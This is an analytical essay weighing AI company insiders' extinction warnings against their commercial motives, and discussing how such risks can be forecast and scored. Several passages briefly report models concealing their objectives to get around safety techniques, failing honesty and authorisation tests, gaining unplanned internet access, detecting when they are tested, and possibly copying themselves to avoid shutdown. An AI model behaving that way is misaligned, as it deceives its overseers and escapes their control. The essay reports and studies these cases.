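Several of the people warning about AI also began doing so before they had an AI company to promote. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, most of a year before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Elon Musk was warning about AI by 2014, nine years before he started xAI. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner that year, hoping to get him to tone down his warnings. These dates are good evidence that the original worry was sincere, but weaker evidence about statements made in 2026, since someone can hold a belief honestly for years and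 later find it commercially useful.

The critics may also have the causes in the wrong order. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of existential risk drives hype and investment, and offers a simpler explanation: ChatGPT made people invest in AI, and the investment then made others worry about where it would lead.

It is also unclear whether fear is good marketing. In a March 2026 NBC poll, 57% of respondents said AI's risks outweighed its potential benefits, according to Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping*. Altman mocked Anthropic for "fear-based marketing" when it restricted access to Mythos, a model that is good at finding security flaws. OpenAI soon restricted its own security tool, which suggests either that fear is good marketing or that both companies had found a real danger.

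Anthropic's prospectus is a better test because the company was using it to sell shares. If extinction impressed investors, Anthropic should have dwelt on it there, but thezvi finds that the company plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. However, the founders' letter does link power and danger in the way Serazio describes. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes their remark that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good".

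The strength of the regulatory-capture argument depends on the rule. A law that covers only very large models would apply first to Anthropic and OpenAI and exempt most startups until they tried to train something as big. Rules that apply to everyone, or that let the leading companies choose their own auditors, deserve more suspicion. Sacks proposes that the two companies just slow down, but he recognises the problem with pausing when he talks about China. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* quotes him as saying, "If we just pause all development, they will race ahead." Anthropic has the same reason not to slow down without OpenAI.

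### Does talk of extinction reduce concern about present harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential threats, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were or how much those outcomes would matter.

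Headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently make people less concerned about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Respondents also rated those harms as more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

One result did suggest that reading about extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. In the May 2024 experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses (adjusted P = 0.051). When Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question in June with 4,800 people, the rating was 0.11 points higher. The P-value of 0.45 for that difference implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2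 points lower to 0.4 points higher. A small distraction effect is still possible, but one as large as May's is unlikely.

The experiments measured what individuals think just after reading a few headlines. A person can take on a new worry without giving up an old one, but a parliamentary committee has fixed hours and a foundation has a fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the finding leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Nobody has tested that claim with an experiment like these, and doing so would be hard.

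### Reasons to play the danger down

People in the industry also have reasons to say less than they believe. Calling a product potentially lethal worries customers and gives lawyers a statement to quote after an accident. Sacks, who thinks the companies exaggerate their altruism, says they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enable a damaging cyberattack. Politicians also react to warnings. According to Townhall, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a cabinet-level AI agency within days of Coxon's resignation.

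Altman's statements have become milder as OpenAI has become more valuable. In 2015 he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity, but in November 2023 he said he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct. He may have changed his mind for good reasons, such as finding that language models mostly do what people ask. But outsiders can't tell whether he did or was being cautious for commercial reasons, just as they can't tell whether a warning is sincere or meant to sell a product. They also can't check Coxon's claim that executives admit more fear in private.

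The prospectus reflects both pressures. American companies that sell shares to the public must disclose the risks to investors. The State of AI, a news site, argues that Anthropic risked little by talking about extinction until it had to do so in a document that its officers and directors sign. This makes an outright falsehood less likely, but it also gives lawyers a reason to list every danger, however remote, because leaving one out could lead to a lawsuit. The sentence about existential risk would probably have appeared even if Anthropic's management thought the chance was tiny. A more specific admission is more informative, because a company has little reason to volunteer one that isn't true. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing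 their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned may decline.

Huang's dismissals deserve the same discount as Amodei's warnings, since Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown. In both cases, the speaker's interest makes the statement less informative, but it isn't a reason to believe the opposite.

### How far a statement should move a reader

A warning is evidence that the risk is serious only if people are likelier to give it when the risk is serious than when it isn't. Statisticians call the number of times likelier the likelihood ratio. To use it, a reader expresses their confidence as odds and multiplies:

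odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a reader is 30% confident that the risk is serious, which is odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Executives have some reason to sound alarmed either way, so suppose their warnings are only 1.5 times as likely if the risk is serious as if it isn't. Hearing one raises the odds to 0.64, or 39% confidence. Now suppose the reader, starting again from 30%, instead sees someone make a personal sacrifice that is four times as likely if the risk is serious. The odds rise to 1.71, or 63% confidence. The ratios of 1.5 and 4 are illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones.

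To convert this confidence into a p(doom), the reader has to define "serious". The table is based on an assumed 10% chance of extinction this century if the risk is serious and 0.1% if it isn't.

| Likelihood ratio | Confidence that the risk is serious | Reader's chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 30% | 3.1% |
| 1.5 (words, for illustration) | 39% | 4.0% |
| 4 (a costly act, for illustration) | 63% | 6.4% |

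The first row applies to readers who think the companies would give the same warnings whether or not the danger is real. These readers ignore the warnings and stay at 30%. A lower estimate would make sense only if companies were *less* likely to warn when the danger is real. Critics who treat the marketing motive as a sign that AI is safe overlook this.

A costly signal is an act that would require a large sacrifice from someone who didn't believe what it implies. It is better evidence than words because it rules out most lying, but sincere people can still be wrong. Suppose 60% of researchers would come to believe AI is dangerous if it were, and 40% would come to believe it even if it weren't. Perfect proof that one of them believes it would then have a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5, and no sacrifice could raise it further. For a ratio of 4, researchers' beliefs would have to follow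 the facts much more closely, for instance with 80% believing AI is dangerous if it were and 20% if it weren't.

### Resignations

Coxon gave up more than most people who have left AI companies in alarm. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he resigned after four months at Anthropic, where staff must stay six months to keep their shares. Mills notes that others who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably collected theirs. Anthropic was valued at roughly $1.5 trillion when it went public, according to Wilcox, so Coxon may have given up a lot of money, although the size of his grant hasn't been disclosed. He still owns shares in OpenAI.

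Some columnists think his exit was more planned than it looked. Wilcox writes that a communications firm was seeking interviews for him. Townhall reports that the Wall Street Journal published its story 18 minutes before he posted. It also reports that the first three accounts to spread the post belong to people who run groups that have received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs the giving of Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. Both pieces are partisan, and their claims need checking. Even if the claims are true, someone who sincerely wanted to warn the world would also want publicity, and he still gave up his shares.

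The resignation is good evidence that Coxon believes what he says. It is weaker evidence of anything hidden, because he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety. He worried that pressure to race would force companies to cut corners in future.

News of a resignation is also weaker evidence than the resignation itself, because the companies have thousands of employees and only those who quit in public make the news. Anthropic has about 5,300 staff, according to thezvi. Suppose each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of resigning in public alarm if the risk isn't serious, and a 4 in 1,000 chance if it is. Any particular employee is then four times as likely to resign if the risk is serious. But the chance that at least one employee resigns that year is 99.5% if the risk isn't serious and practically 100% if it is, so a headline that an Anthropic researcher has quit in alarm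 should barely change a reader's estimate of the risk.

The number of resignations is more informative. At those made-up rates, about five resignations a year would suggest the lower risk and about 21 the higher one. Reporter.gr describes Coxon as one of the first to leave Anthropic over safety, which, taken alone, fits the lower rate better. However, frightened employees may stay because they have valuable unvested shares or hope to change the company from inside.

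### Pauses and a cancelled launch

OpenAI has also taken safety measures that set back its own work. It stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks in August after finding safety risks in Astra, according to Miranda's *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (2026). In September it suspended training and evaluation of its most powerful models after one of them gained limited internet access. It also cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026).

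A company might do all this without believing that AI could kill everyone. OpenAI said the cancelled model wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised, and few businesses would pay for an agent like that. Sacks argues that after the attack on Hugging Face it is "simply good business" to give up some power for reliability. The cancellation shows that OpenAI's tests found a real fault and that its managers acted on it, but it is much weaker evidence of whether those managers fear extinction.

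The delays were also short. UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* reports that OpenAI restarted training on 1 October with internet access blocked. On 23 October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after the cancellation and said it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that Astra was OpenAI's first public model with a "high" rating for AI self-improvement, the ability Coxon fears most, and that OpenAI added monitoring and stricter filters. A pause that lasted until OpenAI had fallen behind a rival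 would be much stronger evidence, because a company would accept that only if it feared something worse than losing the race.

### Pledges and laws

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it wouldn't pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A company that had stopped believing in the danger might make this change, but so might one that still believed in it and expected less careful rivals to carry on. The change is therefore weak evidence about the risk. It is much stronger evidence that voluntary promises are unreliable, since Anthropic dropped this one as its models were becoming powerful enough for the promise to matter. thezvi also concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does.

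Support for binding law is harder to take back, because a company can't repeal a statute when it becomes inconvenient. Many AI executives have claimed to want government oversight, but Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, an early American attempt at binding safety rules for AI. Endorsing regulation in general doesn't commit a company to anything, so a company that wanted credit for supporting regulation without being constrained by it would endorse the idea and oppose specific bills.

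Amodei's request for mandatory audits is better evidence than general support, but Townhall is right that audits cost Anthropic relatively little. Supporting strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if it took reasonable care, would be a stronger signal. A company that thought its models were safe might accept that too, so his support would mostly show that he wasn't trying to burden his rivals.

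### Why believers keep building

Sacks told CBS that it made no sense to run a frontier AI company while thinking that frontier AI would end humanity. Many people have the same reaction, and Coxon tried to answer it in his resignation posts, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates. He wrote that many people at OpenAI haven't really absorbed the danger, while people at Anthropic understand it well but think they have to get there first because nobody else will behave responsibly.

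That position is at least coherent. Suppose a chief executive thinks the risk of catastrophe is 25% if a careless rival builds superintelligence first and 20% if his own company does. He would keep racing even though he believed the project was the most dangerous in history. Continued racing is still some evidence against a serious risk, because people who see no danger are more likely to race. If 70% of company heads would race when the risk is serious and 95% when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is about 0.74, and a reader who had put the probability of a serious risk at 30% should lower it to 24%.

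The belief that someone else will build it anyway is also convenient for people who want to build it. Each company can use the others as an excuse, and each one that races makes that excuse more accurate for the rest. Coxon thinks taking this gamble requires extraordinary confidence that no better path exists, but nobody can see how hard the companies looked for one.

### What insiders can see

Employees of frontier developers use models before release, know how fast internal results are improving, and hear what colleagues say in private. Sacks concedes this in his reply to Amodei and Altman, writing "I don't see what you see in the lab". Coxon told Mills that models now detect when people are testing them, and that this is "just a daily fact" of the work. Reporter.gr reports that Coxon's colleagues use words like "crunchtime" and "endgame" for the approach of self-improving AI.

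Much of this knowledge becomes public within months, when a company releases the model or reports an incident. Insiders' earlier claims about capabilities can then be checked, and their record is mixed. The fears about GPT-2 were not borne out. Anthropic's warning about Mythos came with evidence, since the model had found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems. Coxon has also predicted that things could already be out of control by the end of 2027.

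Insiders have less of an advantage on the rest of the argument. A researcher who trains language models has no special knowledge of whether an AI system could defeat an army, whether governments would react in time or whether a pathogen could reach everyone, because these are questions about war, politics and biology. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists have mostly assumed the people who make the technology must know best, and quotes the linguist Emily Bender's objection to "how expertise is being constructed" in the coverage. She is right that building AI doesn't make someone an expert on extinction, though it does make them an expert on how quickly AI is improving, which most of the forecasts depend on.

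Staff at AI companies are also self-selected. People who think AI is mostly hype rarely apply to a frontier developer, and people who think building it is unforgivable don't apply either. Those who do apply tend to believe that AI will be enormously powerful and that working on it can be justified. Almost all staff would hold the first belief even if it were false. Anthropic also attracts people who already worry about safety, as Coxon did. He and Hubinger agree that AI might kill everyone, but part of that agreement existed before either of them had seen the company's models.

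### Why ten colleagues aren't ten witnesses

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column, published before Coxon resigned, counted at least ten people who had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology. It argued that this number made the warnings worth taking seriously, whereas one or two resignations would be easy to dismiss as outliers. The number is stronger evidence the more independently those people reached their views.

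Suppose again that one warning has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Ten fully independent warnings would have a combined ratio of 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and would raise a reader's estimate from 30% to 96%. If all ten people had repeated the same argument from one source, their warnings would count as one, and the estimate would rise only to 39%.

The truth lies somewhere between. Statisticians have a standard formula for the number of independent witnesses that *n* equally correlated ones are worth:

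effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*),

where *r* is the correlation between them, from 0 for complete independence to 1 for complete dependence. With ten colleagues and a correlation of 0.5, chosen here for illustration, the effective number is 1.8 and the reader ends up at about 47%. Adding more colleagues hardly helps. At that correlation even a thousand of them never count for more than two, which would take the reader to 49%.

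Insiders who warn about AI share many influences. They read the same books, especially Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which came out the year before Altman's 2015 post, and they move between the same few companies. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger called Coxon correct within a day of Coxon's resignation. Musk took his figure partly from Geoffrey Hinton. A shared source doesn't make an argument wrong, but it means readers should examine the argument rather than count the people who repeat it.

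Warnings from people with different training, employers and funders would add more evidence. Hinton is a partial example, since he left Google in 2023 to speak more freely and, as far as anyone has reported, owns no Anthropic shares. A prominent sceptic who changed their mind after seeing new results would add even more, because neither selection nor loyalty would explain the change.

The critics aren't independent of one another either. Seymour and Marx both published the sales-pitch argument on 16 September 2026, a week after Coxon's posts, and neither had inside evidence about what the executives really believe.

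## Can anyone forecast an event without precedent?

Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade wasn't unreasonable, and added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026). If he is right, it is hard to say why 10% would be more reasonable than 0.1%. Honest forecasters with no stake in the industry face the same problem, so allowing for motives doesn't solve it.

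Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the problem rules out using these numbers in public policy. They made their case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published by AI as Normal Technology in 2024. They don't object to forecasting for research or private decisions, but they think a government that restricts people's freedom must justify it with more than a forecaster's hunch. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways: counting past cases, deducing it from a theory, or pointing to a record of accurate forecasts. They argue that all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

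### Counting and deducing

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of a group of similar drivers, called a reference class. Choosing the class always involves some judgment, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. For human extinction from AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether developers will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

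A simple formula shows how much the choice matters. Laplace's rule of succession, an old method for events that have never happened, gives something that hasn't occurred in *n* years a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) in the next year. The answer for AI extinction depends almost entirely on when the counting starts:

| Start of the count | Years without extinction | Chance next year |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance of the human species | About 300,000 | 0.0003% |
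| The 1956 workshop that gave AI its name | 70 | 1.4% |
| Release of ChatGPT in 2022 | 4 | 17% |

Each row applies the rule correctly, and no data could show which row is the right one.

Smaller disasters don't help much either. Analysts can plot the death tolls of thousands of terrorist attacks and extrapolate to larger ones. But in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that AI has killed too few people to support a trend line. Extrapolating from those few deaths would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction, but the estimate would be based on present AI, and people are worried about future AI.

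A good theory can make up for missing cases, as it does for asteroids. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how impacts become rarer as they get larger. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin farming. Together, these methods give a probability that most experts can accept. An unprecedented event can therefore have a well-founded probability, but only if there is a reliable model of it. For AI, no equation links a system's abilities to the chance of losing control of it. Researchers have tried to predict when human-level AI will arrive by estimating how many computations the brain performs, but even a correct prediction wouldn't give the chance of losing control.

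Narayanan and Kapoor are right that none of this yields a number everyone should accept, but they go too far in saying that we can learn nothing from the comparisons. A loose comparison can be a good reason to revise an estimate, even if it can't produce one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 follow-up to its tournament, for example, one worried participant lowered an estimate after learning how often other species had died out when humans arrived.

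### Why a good record is hard to recognise

That leaves the forecaster's record. The usual measure is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. On average, forecasters get their best score by reporting what they really believe.

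The score works well for rain but poorly for rare disasters. Suppose Anna gives each of a long series of possible disasters a 0.1% chance, and Ben gives each a 1% chance. Whenever a disaster fails to happen, Anna beats Ben by about 0.0001. When one does happen, she loses to him by about 0.018, which wipes out her lead from some 180 quiet cases. Over the whole series Anna comes out ahead if disasters happen in fewer than 0.55% of cases, halfway between the two forecasts. If Ben is right and the true rate is 1%, she can still lead by luck:

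| Independent cases with known outcomes | Chance that Anna leads although Ben is right |
|---|---|
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 7% |
| 2,000 | 1% |

It would therefore take thousands of cases to separate the two forecasters with much confidence, and extinction can happen only once.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a harder test, in which two forecasters answer questions about events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Both always give the true probability, except that one never answers below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that an evaluator using the Brier score would need about a trillion forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better score. With the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, the evaluator would still need about a hundred million.

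These totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck on ordinary questions outweighs the tiny difference on rare ones. If they answered the same questions, their scores on the ordinary ones would cancel out. The Brier score would then require roughly 80,000 questions, about 800 of them on events with a true probability below 1%. That is far fewer than a trillion, but no forecaster has a record like that, let alone one on events resembling the loss of control of AI.

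They also think the scoring pushes estimates upward. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to choose the high end of their range. This is only partly a distortion. Someone who finds 0.1% and 1% equally plausible does best under either score by answering 0.55%, the average of the two. That is also the right probability given their beliefs, and it seems too high only to a reader who expected the lower figure.

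The worry about reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers, is harder to answer. Now that the 2022 tournament's medians are public, anyone in a similar contest can score well by adjusting them slightly. Estimates could therefore converge over the years without anyone learning anything about AI.

### Claims that could turn out false

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to the predictions themselves. In a CNN report that Scripps News carried, she said that "scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". A claim is falsifiable if some observation could prove it wrong.

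"AI will kill everyone by 2036" meets Khlaaf's standard, because anyone alive in 2037 could refute it. "There is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2036" doesn't, because it already gives survival a 90% chance. A single 10% forecast of rain can't be refuted either, and meteorologists can test such forecasts only because they make thousands of them. A claim that the risk from AI is one in a million is no easier to refute, since every year without a catastrophe is consistent with both estimates. The standard therefore gives readers no reason to prefer the lower one.

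The lack of precedent is a stronger objection to the reasoning behind the estimates. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who also trained as a microbiologist, told CNN that policy needs a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks the exact method hardly matters, because an AI that kept improving itself would find methods no human had imagined. His argument has some merit, since a beginner can predict losing to a chess champion without predicting a single move. But that prediction is based on many past games between champions and beginners. No one has seen a superintelligence take on humanity, so the comparison assumes the point in dispute.

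Someone who argues this way still needs to say what would count against the theory. The 2023 follow-up shows that this is possible. Its best crux, about AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown, has a deadline of 2030, and people on both sides accepted it in advance.

### Doing without a number

Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor within weeks. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, she argues that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because the public can track who predicts AI progress accurately. She also argues that probabilities complement scenarios and verbal predictions.

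Another reply is that any decision about AI policy implies a judgment about the size of the risk, even if nobody states a number. A government that lets a company train a more powerful model acts as if the risk were low enough to accept, and one that forbids it acts as if the risk were too high. Narayanan and Kapoor also use probabilities themselves. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, once called her 15% estimate optimistic. They reply that 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimist, which puts their upper limit for that label near 0.015%. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader commented under the essay that it is hard to claim this confidently if nobody can estimate the risk.

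However, a decision tells us much less about a risk estimate than a forecast does. A government that permits a training run has shown only that it puts the risk below some limit, and it might make the same choice at 0.4% and at 0.004%. Many decisions don't require a more exact estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. That is sensible advice for cheap precautions, but it doesn't settle what to do about expensive ones, which are worthwhile only if the risk is large.

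Forecasters can also express their uncertainty by giving a range. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculates a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI but considers the single figure misleading. He prefers to give a range of possible risks spanning several orders of magnitude, and he finds that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the risk is 0.01%, a 40% chance that it is 1%, and a 10% chance that it is 30%. The average is about 3.4%, most of it from the last possibility, although the person is 90% sure that the risk is no higher than 1%. For a single bet, only the average matters. But a government can also see from the spread that research could move the estimate a long way in either direction, and may be worth paying for before the government makes an irreversible choice. The 10% weight on the worst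 case is still as much a judgment as any p(doom), and nobody can check it either.

Another reader of the essay argued that lawmakers need to know how much a particular rule would change the risk, which they can't learn from an overall probability of doom, even one given as a range. With asteroids, they can compare the risk with and without an attempt to deflect one. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway so that they can sell them.

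Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, as long as the outcome is clear and relevant to the real world. As a bad example, they cite a Metaculus question on whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters together put the probability at 96%. But the question defined intelligence by performance on graduate exams, so they could agree with the forecast and still think it meant little for policy. Better questions give forecasters a track record that people can examine, and several groups now have one.

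### The 2022 tournament's first results

The XPT included questions on nearer events so that its organisers could later compare short-range accuracy with views on long-range risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions with known outcomes. On AI, nearly everyone expected too little. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

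| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A forecaster who gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance has a Brier score of 0.95 on that question, and one who gave it 8.6% has a score of 0.84. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. But rapid improvement in language models lies behind all four results, so a forecaster who misjudged that trend would have missed all four, and the misses shouldn't be counted as separate failures.

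On climate technology, forecasters made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which suggests that their better result on AI was partly due to a general expectation of rapid progress.

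The groups did about equally well across all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to rule out chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Yet individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even that didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

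These results weaken a common argument for trusting superforecasters on extinction. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) preferred superforecasters' estimates of biological catastrophe to those of specialists, partly because superforecasters had done better than academics at forecasting the range of likely effects of development programmes, though it acknowledged that such evidence was scant. Narayanan and Kapoor say that anyone who gives weight to the XPT figures should choose the superforecasters', because domain experts usually forecast worse. In the XPT, however, domain experts forecast about as well as superforecasters, and better on AI.

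The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on short-range questions with their estimates of various disasters by 2100 and found correlations close to zero. A reader therefore can't settle on a p(doom) by picking out the most accurate forecasters, because they hold the same mixture of views as the inaccurate ones. The test had only 38 questions, just a few of them on AI, so it could have missed a modest relationship. More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

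### Surveys and panels

Katja Grace's surveys of AI researchers also produced forecasts that can now be checked against events. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* noted that respondents expected AI to reach many milestones within a decade, which would eventually make it possible to test how reliable their forecasts were. In 2016 they expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, and language models did so about three years early.

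The forecasts from the 2023 round became outdated faster. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that researchers saw at least a 50% chance that AI would be able to download and improve an open language model on its own by 2028. By the end of 2025, the best AI already scored above the human expert baseline on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems that includes such work. Researchers also expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal. By November 2026, Paul Christiano was citing hundreds of new mathematical results from AI systems. If even one of them is good enough for such a journal, AI reached that milestone about 19 years early.

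One early arrival doesn't prove a forecast wrong. The dates mark a 50% chance, so about half of all milestones should come sooner. A fair evaluation would cover all 39 tasks in the survey, including physical ones such as wiring a new house, which researchers expected in 17 years. It would also have to account for how Grace's team phrased the question. Researchers who named a year for a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed dates implied 34 years. The field's forecasts could look badly wrong or roughly right depending on which version an evaluator chose.

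Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) lists the year by which researchers in each survey round gave such machines a 50% chance of existing: 2061, then 2059, 2047 and 2042. Forecasters who use all the available evidence should sometimes move their dates later and sometimes earlier, but these researchers have moved theirs earlier every time. Between 2022 and 2023 the date moved 12 years earlier, while their dates for 32 specific tasks moved one year earlier on average. They seem to have changed their view of how far AI had to go much more than their expectations of what it would do next.

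LEAP's forecasters have also had trouble keeping up with AI progress. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked them about METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task that AI completes four times out of five, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. That passed the public's forecast and covered more than four fifths of the rise experts had expected over eight months.

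Superforecasters seem to have learned from such surprises. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, they raised their forecasts of AI's effect on society by about twice as much as experts did. They now expect AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expect. The experts still disagree widely on some questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of LEAP's experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of mathematics' most famous open questions, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. These forecasts may take a while to score even after a solution appears, because the institute that awards the prize waits two years after publication.

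People who are very worried about AI can forecast its progress well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* grades the survey forecasts of 421 people. Three quarters of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that machines that outperform people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
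|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

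The group predicted AI's test scores more accurately than its effects in the world. It underestimated what customers would pay for AI and overestimated how much the public would worry about it. OpenAI also raised its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high", which the group had given only a 30% chance. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so a year of results didn't show whose expectations about the future were better.

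### Individual forecasters

Hinton made one of the best-known bad forecasts about AI. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would clearly outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ them. He has since said that he spoke too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. That explains much of the mistake, because software did become good at reading scans, but radiologists also advise other doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for the result. Hinton overestimated how quickly a new ability would change a profession, and a forecast of extinction depends on a far larger change.

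Company chiefs have made dated predictions too. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei as saying at Davos in 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things "by 2026 or 2027". That date hasn't passed. Elon Musk expected AI to be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. On most readings he was wrong, since four months later the best systems could reliably complete software tasks of only about an hour and a half. But there is no agreed test for "more intelligent", so he could dispute this.

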